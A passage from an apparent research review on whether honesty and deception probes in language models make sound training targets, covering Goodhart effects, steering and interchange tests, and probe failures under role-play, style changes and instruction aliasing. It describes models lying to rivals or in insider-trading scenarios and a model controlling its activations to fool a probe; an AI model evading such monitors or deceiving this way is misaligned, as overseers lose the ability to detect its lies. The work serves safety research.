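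Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure that correlates with a goal, but does so in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the metric without improving their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favor length, and optimizing against it then makes answers longer without making them better.

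Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The standard story, possibly a legend, is that British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The same effect would occur if a language model knew about a probe and deliberately controlled its own activations to get a good reading from the probe. *Scaling Laws* did not expect to capture this effect because the models it studied in 2022 were not powerful enough for such strategies, but it warned that later models could be.

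The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, but distinguishing the types is useful for probes. Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect probe, including one that measures a true driver with some noise. Extremal Goodhart can also affect a probe that measures a driver, if training pushes far enough, and adversarial Goodhart depends on the model's abilities.

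Causal Goodhart is the form of Goodhart's law that arises specifically from reading a correlate. It can appear at the first step of training, even in a model with no strategy. Gupta and colleagues warn that a deception probe may respond to high-stakes vocabulary or villainous personas. If it does, training on its score could remove those cues and leave the deception.

Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguish selection from intervention. Picking the highest-scoring cases from an existing population doesn't change the causal structure, so it risks only regressional and extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart can occur only when someone changes the system. A developer who uses a probe to choose the best of ten responses from a fixed model is selecting, while one who updates the model's weights to raise the score is intervening and may get a very different result from the same probe.

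### A worked example with two variables

The size of this difference is easiest to see in a small model. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Let D be a causal driver of honest behavior, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let C be a correlate, such as cautious wording, with

C = 0.8D + e

where e is independent noise with variance 0.36. The variance of C is then 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The probe sees C exactly but sees D only as X = D + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. All the variables follow normal distributions.

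The probe's score is aX + bC, with a and b chosen by least squares to predict D as well as possible. X has variance 2, its covariance with C is 0.8, and the covariances of X and C with D are 1 and 0.8. The best weights therefore satisfy

2a + 0.8b = 1

0.8a + b = 0.8

The second equation gives b = 0.8 − 0.8a. Substituting this into the first gives 1.36a = 0.36, so a = 0.265 and b = 0.588. The share of D's variance that the score explains is R² = 1 × a + 0.8 × b = 0.735.

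The probe puts more than twice as much weight on the correlate as on the driver because the correlate appears more clearly in its inputs. These weights give the best linear estimate of D from those inputs. The estimate is also calibrated, meaning that among naturally occurring examples, those that score one unit higher have a D that is one unit higher on average.

Now suppose training has to raise the score by one unit, and can push D directly by an amount d and C directly by an amount c. Suppose also that it minimizes the penalty 4d² + c², so that moving D is penalized four times as much as moving C by the same amount. This would make sense if changing how a model decides what to assert were harder than changing its tone.

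If C is downstream of D, pushing D by d also raises C by 0.8d. The requirement is then

0.265d + 0.588(0.8d + c) = 0.735d + 0.588c = 1

At the lowest cost, each push is proportional to its effect on the score divided by its cost. That makes d proportional to 0.735/4 and c to 0.588, and scaling both so that the score rises by exactly 1 gives

d = (0.735/4) / (0.735²/4 + 0.588²) = 0.184/0.481 = 0.38

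D rises by 0.38, although calibration predicted a rise of 1. Most of the gain in the score comes from pushing C directly, by 1.22.

If D and C are correlated only because a hidden common cause affects both, pushing D does nothing to C. The requirement becomes 0.265d + 0.588c = 1, and

d = (0.265/4) / (0.265²/4 + 0.588²) = 0.066/0.364 = 0.18

With equal costs and C downstream of D, the factor of 4 disappears:

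d = 0.735 / (0.735² + 0.588²) = 0.735/0.887 = 0.83

The same method covers the remaining cases. The last row of the table shows, for comparison, a case where C causes D. Pushing C by c then raises D by 0.8c, so C is also a driver.

| Causal structure | Rise in D when D costs four times as much to move | Rise in D at equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| C is downstream of D | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| A common cause affects both | 0.18 | 0.64 |
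| C is a cause of D | 1.07 | 1.27 |

All six results come from the same data, weights and R² of 0.735. They differ only in the causal structure and the relative difficulty of moving each variable, and the probe's training set contains no information about either. Collecting more examples of the same kind would make the estimates of a and b more precise but would not help a developer predict which result will occur.

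If the developer instead selects existing responses that score one unit higher, without changing the model, their average D is one unit higher in every row. The probe becomes miscalibrated only when training changes the variables. In the first case, the score then overstates the improvement in D by 0.62, so the developer also loses an accurate monitor.

### When pressure on a correlate still helps

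Defenders of probe training can point out that D rises in every cell of the table. In this model, training on a correlate does increase honesty, though by less than expected. If extra caution in the wording is harmless, a developer might accept a gain of 0.38. The argument is weaker if the caution makes answers worse or if other parts of training lower D, since a small gain may not offset either loss.

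Training can even raise the driver D by more than calibration predicts if the correlate C is tied closely enough to it. Suppose C can change only through D. Raising the score by one unit then requires raising D by 1/0.735, or 1.36. If training instead acts on a common cause that affects D and C equally, each unit of increase in both adds 0.265 + 0.588 = 0.853 to the score, so D rises by 1.17 per unit of score. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this case, but they note that the remaining correlation between measure and goal is then weaker, so further optimization may do less good. The result depends on how hard the correlate is to fake, which is close to Nanda's question of how easily a model can disguise a feature without harming its own reasoning.

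Another possible defense is to limit how strongly training optimizes the probe's reading, but how well this works depends on the probe's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure equal to the goal plus a random error. When the error follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak, and selecting for a higher measure still improves the goal. When the error has a heavier power-law tail than the goal, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Moderate selection might then help even though strong selection does harm. An ordinary test set contains few examples with such extreme scores, so a developer would have trouble telling which case applies before training reached them.

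Developers can also build a probe that relies less on correlates they know about. Klein started with probes chosen for accuracy. When only the food opinion changed, their service score shifted by 69 percent of the gap between classes. He then removed the food direction from some probes and chose whichever did best on reviews where the two opinions conflicted. The shift fell to 34 percent, and AUROC fell by only 0.007. This method requires labels for the correlate, so it doesn't help with correlates that nobody has thought of.

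In the worked example, the most accurate probe isn't the best training target. A probe that uses only X and ignores C would give X a weight of 0.5 and have an R² of 0.5, compared with 0.735 for the original probe. But as long as training can't exploit the noise in X, every rise in its score has to come from D. When C was downstream and D was hard to move, raising the original probe's score by one unit took about 2.08 units of effort. The same effort applied to the less accurate probe would raise D by 0.72, almost twice as much as with the original. To choose the better target, a developer has to know which of the original probe's inputs is the driver, and would need to intervene on the model to find out.

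## The case for choosing targets by causal intervention

The third view is that developers should run such interventions before choosing a training target, and train only on directions shown to drive the behavior. On this view, a direction should be called "honesty" only if moving activations along it makes the model more or less honest, even if its probe accuracy is high.

This standard suits training through a linear probe, which pushes activations along the probe's weight vector w, because steering along w makes the same change by hand. If steering doesn't change the model's behavior, training could also raise the probe's score without improving the behavior. A developer can check this before training.

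*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a method for reading a concept deserves more trust if it also lets researchers control the concept. The paper makes this argument about understanding models, so using interventions to choose training targets extends it. Most of the evidence for doing so comes from studies that steered models without training them.

### Three interventions and what each tests

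Steering, ablation and interchange interventions test different things about a unit-length direction v. If steering along v changes the behavior as the concept predicts, a push along v is sufficient to produce the change, at least in that setting. This doesn't show that the model normally uses v to produce the behavior. Ablation tests necessity. If removing the component along v eliminates the behavior, the model needed that component.

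An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. It replaces the base activation with

h(base) + (v·h(source) − v·h(base))v

After an interchange, the activation matches the source along v and the base in every other respect, which tests whether v carries a specific value. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) uses the example of birth years. Suppose the base is a person born in the 1920s, whose activation measures −1 along v, and the source is one born in the 1980s, whose activation measures 2. The intervention adds 3v to the base activation. If v carries the decade of birth, the model should now place the first person's birth in the 1980s. In a steering test, any shift toward later years would count as a success, but an interchange succeeds only if the model gives the right decade. An interchange also uses only values along v that the model produces on real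 inputs.

Zou and colleagues propose four tests for a direction:

- Correlation: does it predict the concept on familiar and unfamiliar data?
- Manipulation: does strengthening or suppressing it change behavior?
- Termination: does removing it make performance worse?
- Recovery: if researchers remove the concept completely and put back only this direction, does performance return?

Manipulation corresponds to steering, and termination corresponds to ablation. Zou and colleagues call a direction "sufficient" only if it passes the recovery test, which is stricter than steering because the rest of the concept is missing.

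They compared several directions for utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open Meta model. The direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, classified scenarios most accurately. But adding or subtracting it while the model continued 250 unfinished scenarios had little or no effect on the text. A direction built from the difference between two prompts did well at classification and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The mean-difference direction did best across classification, steering and removal. A sentiment classifier judged the continuations, so the steering test mostly measured how positive the text sounded.

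### Learning a direction from interchanges

All of these directions come from fitting labels or comparing averages, and the intervention serves only as a check afterward. Distributed Alignment Search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, uses the intervention to find the direction in the first place. For birth years in Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Start with a random direction v at one layer, on the last token of the person's name.
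2. Choose a base person and a source person, and carry out the interchange along v.
3. Let the model complete "was born in 19" and compute the decade it expects, the average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by their probabilities.
4. Take the squared difference between this and the source's true decade as the loss.
5. Adjust v by gradient descent to reduce the loss, leaving the model's weights alone, and repeat with other pairs.

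The search tests only whether swapping along v moves the answer to the right place, not whether v predicts birth years. Emneby and colleagues compared its result with an ordinary least-squares probe and a ridge probe, both fitted to 8,000 prompts. The ridge probe adds a penalty λ on large weights, and they chose the λ that gave the best interchanges.

| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error after interchange | Angle to the searched direction |
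|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Always guessing the average birth year would give a prediction error of 1, and not intervening would give an interchange error of 13.7. The least-squares probe was therefore the best detector on this data but had essentially no effect on the model. The direction with the largest effect was a poor detector.

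The reason is visible in the formula for a probe's weights. If the activations are split into uncorrelated directions, a ridge probe fitted to n examples gives each one the weight

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

and a least-squares probe is the case where λ is 0. With 8,000 examples, a direction that has variance 0.01 and no real connection to the target will typically show a covariance of about 0.0011 by chance. Least squares gives it a weight of 0.11. A direction with variance 4 and a genuine covariance of 0.4 gets only 0.10. Setting λ to 10,000, the value that worked best on Llama, makes λ/n equal to 1.25 and changes these weights to 0.0009 and 0.076. The penalty removes most of the noise and keeps most of the signal.

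Testing the probe on new data would have exposed the problem on Llama, where the least-squares probe's error rose to 0.38 on held-out people. But it would not have exposed the problem on a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied. In that model, the least-squares probe predicted held-out examples about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but steering with the least-squares probe still had almost no effect.

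The ridge result suggests that researchers could apply the third view with little compute by fitting a dozen probes for accuracy and choosing among them by intervention. However, the evidence covers only one language model and one numerical fact, and even the best direction removed only about half of the interchange error. Distributed Alignment Search also requires a correct output for every swap, which for birth years is the source's decade. For honesty, swapping an honest source into a lying base should make the model give the answer it represents as true, so researchers would first have to establish what that answer is.

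### Shifting answers toward the truth

A direction for truth and a direction for honesty should have different effects when the model represents something false. If a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, an honesty direction should make it answer "Sydney" even when it has a reason to lie, while a truth direction should move it toward "Canberra" if the model also represents the right answer. The founding studies, all from 2023 and on models now several generations old, mostly measured truth rather than honesty.

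Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They worked on attention heads, the components of each layer that move information between tokens. They trained a linear probe on every head to separate true answers from false ones, and the best reached 83.3 percent accuracy. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their preferred setting, and changed each one's output z at every token to

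z + ασθ

where θ is a direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is the strength. They tried several choices of θ, each at its own best strength:

| Direction added | True and informative (%) | True (%) | Side effect on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Random | 31.2 | 32.3 | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 36.3 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

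The side effect is measured using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the model's next-word probabilities moved from their original values. The first score multiplies how true the answers are by how informative they are, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment".

The row for the probe weights is the most relevant to training. Li and colleagues point out that steering along a probe's weights is the same as taking one gradient step on the activation to improve the probe's score. Training through the probe would reward this same change, which gained 4.3 points, compared with 11.8 for steering along the mean difference. Part of the gap may reflect steering strength, because steering along the mean difference also disturbed ordinary text more. But Sadeghi and Becker later held that side effect fixed and still found that steering worked better along directions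 near the mean difference.

In the paper's best-known result, the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Vicuna, a similar model, gave true answers 88.6 percent of the time, up from 55.6 percent, but its informativeness fell from about 93 to 84 percent, so some of its gain in truth came from saying less. When 5 percent of the benchmark's questions were available to learn from, putting examples in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's combined score to 49.5 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for steering.

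Li and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-3 to judge whether answers were true. Their result still has some bearing on honesty, because they added the same vectors for every question. A constant vector contains no information about which answer to a particular question is right, so any new correct answer must draw on information the model already had. The vectors could instead have made the model more likely to reject popular claims in general, which would raise its score on a benchmark of misconceptions. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same vectors also raised accuracy on MMLU from 35.7 to 40.2 percent and on a set of real Google search questions from 46.6 to 51.3 percent, with a smaller gain on a trivia dataset.

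Li and colleagues also found a 40-point gap in accuracy between probes and the model's own answers, which they take as a sign that the model contains information its answers don't reflect. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because a probe can be right half the time by guessing between true and false, while a model writing its own answer doesn't have that 50% baseline.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

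Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied a narrower question with better controls. They gave LLaMA-2 models short statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and had them continue with TRUE or FALSE. To find which activations affected the answer, they ran the model on a true version of the statement, with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and copied activations from that run into the false version, one token and one layer at a time. One group of activations that changed the answer was at the end of the statement and its final punctuation. They looked for a truth direction there because it is the first point at which the whole statement is available.

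They derived directions from one kind of statement, such as facts about cities, and tested them on another, Spanish words and their English meanings. They scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score by the whole gap between the average false statement and the average true one. Then they measured how far the model's answers moved:

effect = (D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

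where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering lifts the false statements to 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. They subtracted the direction to test the reverse change.

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
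|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

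The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But on the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions from the cities data, raising the logistic regression probe's score from "false" to "true" moved the answers only 13 percent of the way, compared with 77 percent for the mean difference. A developer who rewarded the logistic regression probe's score could have seen it rise by the full gap while the answers changed little. On the 70-billion-parameter model the difference was much smaller, and logistic regression was slightly better at moving answers from true to false.

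The scaling contributes to the gap. Raising each probe's score by the full amount takes a shorter push along the logistic regression direction than along the mean difference, so the logistic regression push moved the activations less. This makes the comparison less informative about which direction the model uses, but more informative about training, where the developer rewards the score.

The last two rows pose a problem for the third view. Marks and Tegmark made those directions from text unrelated to facts that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. A probe along such a direction is worse than chance at detecting truth on some of their datasets. The mean-difference direction still moved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers by 0.70 one way and 0.54 the other. They suggest that this happened because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements.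 An intervention can therefore show that a direction drives an answer without showing which concept the direction represents. Researchers still need test cases where the candidate concepts predict different results, as they do for probes.

This study measured how a model labels other people's statements, and its definition of truth explicitly excludes deception. A direction that changes those labels might have no effect on a model that asserts claims it represents as false.

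### Steering out of a lie

Zou and colleagues came closest to testing honesty. They built their honesty direction from paired instructions to be honest or untruthful, and it distinguished the two on new examples over 90 percent of the time. In the steering test, they asked a model for a fact about the world. By default, it said Everest was the highest mountain and gave its height. When they subtracted the direction, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. When they told the model to lie but added the direction, it gave the true answer.

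This is the right kind of test for honesty, because the model presumably represents the right answer throughout and only its report changes. The result also counts against the idea that the direction represents obedience in general, since a more obedient model would have kept lying as instructed. But the direction may represent having received an instruction to be honest, which would override the prompt and produce the same result. Zou and colleagues say that steering toward honesty worked in all cases, but they give only examples, not a success rate.

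To measure the effect, they returned to TruthfulQA, using a multiple-choice version that scores whether the model gives the true answer the highest probability. Adding a fixed honesty direction raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat from 31.0 to 34.1 percent. Using a contrast vector instead raised it to 47.9 percent. They computed this vector separately for each input by running the input with the prompts "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" and subtracting one activation from the other.

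Zou and colleagues treat these gains as gains in honesty because reading a truth direction from the 70-billion-parameter model picked the right answer up to 69.8 percent of the time, compared with 29.9 percent for the model's own probabilities. If the direction tracks what the model represents as true, the model was often dishonest. But the benchmark measured whether answers were true, and a model can represent internally that a claim is false yet repeat it because the misconception is common in its training text, which is different from lying.

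### Confidence and the decision to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues asked whether a model's confidence determines if it answers a question or declines.

They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with no way to decline and then with an option to abstain. The confidence they measured in the first round predicted abstention in the second. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty or any other predictor they tried. This is still a correlation, so they then steered Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose activations they could change.

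For each question, they computed a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They took 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one, all answered correctly, so that the groups would differ in confidence but not in accuracy. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the confidence direction. On 500 other questions, they added this direction to the activations or subtracted it, scaled to at most 6 percent of the activations' usual size.

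Gemma abstained on 28.2 percent of the questions without steering, 66.5 percent with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0 percent with the strongest push toward high confidence. The effect was largest at intermediate layers. This is strong evidence that something along the direction drives abstention, and the model is much newer than those used for the 2023 results.

It is less certain that the direction represents confidence. The margin already includes the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly encode the decision to decline. Kumaran and colleagues address this with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might take. It attributes 67 percent of the effect to a shift in probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26 percent to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given confidence. The 67 percent figure is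 hard to interpret because a model that always picks its most probable option abstains exactly when abstaining is the most probable, so the shift is nearly the same thing as the outcome. The main text also lacks a comparison with random directions, which Li and colleagues included.

In a separate experiment, they told the models to abstain below a stated confidence level and varied that level. The models abstained more often as the required confidence rose, and the confidence measured in the first round still predicted which questions they declined. This result supports the idea that the model compares an internal estimate with a threshold, and it doesn't depend on how they built the steering direction.

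The study mainly measured whether the model answered or declined. It also recorded whether the answers were correct, but it did not test honesty as the MASK benchmark defines it. Declining when unsure is related to honesty, since it is a way of acting on what one represents. As steering moved from low to high confidence, the share of questions answered rose from 33.5 to 93 percent, and accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. For every 100 questions, Gemma gave about 30 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones. Confidence drives behavior, but a developer who rewarded it would get a model that guesses more, so showing that something is a causal driver does not show that it is a safe target.

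### Training toward a direction that steers

Zou and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to what the third view recommends. They attached small trainable matrices to a LLaMA-2 model's attention layers and trained them to reproduce the effect of steering. For each input x, a frozen copy of the model supplied a target activation. In outline,

target = h(x) + α × [h(x with the truthful prompt) − h(x with the untruthful prompt)]

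and the loss was the distance between the trained model's activation and this target. The training inputs were general instructions unrelated to TruthfulQA, and no loss term rewarded correct answers. Accuracy on the benchmark still rose from 31.0 to 42.3 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.9 to 47.5 percent for the 13-billion one. That is less than the contrast vector achieved by steering directly, but the trained model needs no extra computation when it runs.

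They applied the same method to harmlessness, using directions for power-seeking and immorality and a set of text-based games called MACHIAVELLI. Training the 7-billion-parameter model away from these directions lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and hardly changed its reward in the games (19.5 to 19.4). Training it toward them raised its immorality score to 110.0 and lowered its reward to 16.8.

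Training on an internal target can therefore improve behavior that the loss does not measure directly. The form of the loss probably helps too. A probe's linear score can rise without limit and is unaffected by activation changes orthogonal to its direction w, whereas the distance to a target activation is smallest after a shift of fixed size and increases with movement in any other direction. This difference could explain some of the success even if the direction is not a causal driver. A cleaner test of the third view would use the same form of loss to train one copy of a model toward a direction that steers well and another toward a direction that is equally accurate as a probe but steers poorly, then compare their behavior.

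## Whether honesty probes measure honesty

Steering can show that a direction affects behavior without showing which property the direction represents. Researchers usually name a direction after the labels they trained it on, but the standard training set for deception probes contains no lies.

### The instruction-pair probe

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a deception probe that many later studies have tested. Its training examples are almost the same as those behind the Zou probe: true scientific statements, each placed after an honest and a dishonest instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues describe the rest of the method:

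1. Run the model on each instruction and statement, and record the activation at every token of the statement except the last five.
2. Label each activation by the instruction that came before it.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those labels.
4. To score a new response, apply the probe to each token and combine the results, for example by averaging them.

Dropping the last five tokens leaves a sentence that could still end honestly or dishonestly. The probe's training data therefore contains no lies, only activations from a model partway through a true sentence after an instruction to lie.

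Jayabahu cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for this probe on kinds of deception absent from its training data. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the tests included scenarios such as insider trading, in which the model deceived without being instructed to. This is the best evidence for the probe, since a probe that detected only instructions should have found little to detect in those scenarios.

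Jayabahu also gives a formula for how often the instruction label matches actual lying when the model writes its own answers and both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the dishonest instruction]

The label for the instruction and the label for whether the model lied agree when the model tells the truth under the honest instruction or lies under the dishonest one. In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8 percent of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8 percent under the dishonest one, so the labels agreed on 78.5 percent of examples. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so its labels agreed on every example, and no analysis of that data could distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector. Models that follow instructions more reliably therefore produce less informative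 training data.

In a related test, Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no answer, so none could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.95 on new games and new wordings.

In other tests, instruction-trained probes have had mixed results on different kinds of lies. Kumar trained probes on instruction pairs and tested them on examples from the MASK benchmark, where a lie contradicts the model's own belief. The AUROCs for the four Gemma 3 models, from smallest to largest, were 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly. However, it flagged only 9 percent of spontaneous lies by an 8-billion-parameter model and 2 percent by a 70-billion-parameter model.

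In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on instruction pairs. It scored 0.971 on lies the model told under unfamiliar system prompts, but failed on a set of insider-trading transcripts, where it ranked honest answers above lies.

### Perfect aliasing

In Jayabahu's game, a model should tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite, which makes the ambiguity precise. In the main version, the prompt assigns a letter to each value, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with a letter. The letters change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

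On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer always match, so a truth probe fitted on those trials is also a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More ally trials don't separate the two, and neither does testing the probe on held-out ally trials, because the labels match there too.

On rival trials the labels are opposites. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and s₀ its score on a random one where the bit is 0. Counting ties as half,

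AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so the positive and negative examples trade places:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

The scores for truth and for the prescribed answer cover every possible outcome, so they sum to 1. The ally-only probe scored 0.006 for truth on the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, so it scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

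The argument doesn't establish which property an ally-only probe will track. Two of Jayabahu's models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-only probes ranked the truth correctly, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In the deceptive models he plotted layer by layer, the ally-only probe scored 1.000 for truth at some earlier layers and fell below chance only at later ones. The same method can therefore produce a truth probe or its opposite depending on which layer a developer chooses, and the developer can't tell which from the ally trials.

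Fitting a probe on both kinds of trial raised the score for truth to 1.000, but Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data. Fitting on both also requires labeled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying.

Jayabahu also tested whether the mixed probe was only reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them, and the model has to work out the bit. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the bit, the probe could read it by layer 4, so the delay is evidence against simple copying. However, the models in the harder version often failed to deceive, and reinforcement learning never produced one that reliably lied only to rivals.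 These results also don't show that a model uses the bit to choose its answer.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers who compare prompts or training checkpoints must either use one probe throughout or fit a new one for each. Jayabahu tested both approaches with 15 versions of the instruction that told Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals, without changing the model's weights.

Most of the apparent change in the model's representation of truth across wordings came from refitting the probe. Probes fitted only on ally trials, one for each wording, had AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings reversed the representation. A single probe fitted on the default wording and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. On one wording, the refitted and frozen probes were both perfect on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively,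 on the same rival trials.

Differences in behavior didn't explain the spread in scores either. Under two of the wordings, the model lied to rivals about 80 percent of the time, yet the refitted probes for those wordings scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Frozen probes can also give misleading scores. Jayabahu took mixed probes from the version that states the bit and applied them, without refitting, to the version where the model has to infer it. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on a reward-trained Gemma, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether the original readout still works, and a refitted one tests whether any linear readout can be found. A low score from either alone doesn't show that the model fails to represent the truth, so Jayabahu recommends reporting both.

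### Honest text with deceptive features

Gupta and colleagues stress-tested Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-pair probe for Llama 3.3 70B and a second probe trained on role-play, in which characters have a reason to lie or to tell the truth. They reframed both training sets to remove the deception, so every example counts as honest.

For example, the model might play an actor rehearsing the part of a student who makes excuses to a teacher. The prompt supplies the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", and the model recites it. The line comes from the deceptive examples, but here the user knows it's part of a scene.

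Both probes wrongly flagged 87 to 100 percent of recitals, sarcasm, counterfactuals and "wrong answers only" games. They wrongly flagged fewer than 36 percent of the examples in which the model paraphrased or translated a deceptive line. The published examples of these surround the line with remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version", so averaging over all tokens may have diluted the signal. The probes also flagged fewer than 36 percent of the replies the model gave as a visiting alien, but some of those replies may have been true. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

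The probes disagreed most about replies in the role of a medieval peasant who sincerely believes false things. The role-play probe flagged 96 percent of these replies, and the instruction-pair probe flagged 4 percent. Gupta and colleagues count the role-play probe's flags as errors, since the falsehoods come from the character's limited knowledge. Von Klinski and colleagues would count false replies from a similar character, a medieval physician, as lies, because they contradict what the default assistant says. The two groups would therefore disagree about which probe was right, and more data won't settle this until developers decide whether in-character falsehoods count as dishonest.

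A false-positive rate also depends on the threshold. These test sets contain no lies, so they can't show whether the probes would still rank real lies above recitals. False alarms are still a problem for a developer considering a probe as a training target, because training against these probes would penalize a model for sarcasm or acting.

### Changes of style

Kumar tested whether honesty probes still work when the style of the answers changes. He trained probes on plain honest and deceptive answers from four sizes of Gemma 3, then had the models write 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight styles, including pirate, academic, poetic and sarcastic. The probes were nearly perfect on plain answers, but their average AUROC across the eight styles was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for the 4B, 0.609 for the 12B and 0.485 for the 27B. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style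 instructions more closely and so overwrite the cues the probes had learned.

He then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested new probes on the other four. This brought the average for the 27-billion-parameter model to 0.983, and he concludes that the original failure was entirely an artifact of narrow training data. But he had also re-selected the layer, moving from 27 to 34. The results on the four held-out styles show how much difference that made:

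| Style | Plain training, layer 27 | Plain training, layer 34 | Training with four other styles, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the improvement comes from the change of layer (0.436) rather than the styled training examples (0.062). Kumar acknowledges the change and compares the probes fairly at layer 34. The styled examples may also have helped indirectly, since he re-selected the layer while training on them.

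Making a probe less sensitive to style doesn't make it a measure of honesty. The labels in every style still come from the system prompt, and Kumar's original probe scored answers the same whether or not the model lied. He says the augmented probe may simply be a more robust detector of deceptive prompts. It probably picks up more than vocabulary, since a classifier based on word frequencies did no better than guessing on the 27-billion-parameter model's plain answers.

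### Lies and honest answers in the same words

Al Zami and colleagues studied lies that can't be detected from their wording. They used Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, and focused on the part where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The denial is a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer, and honest if it doesn't know.

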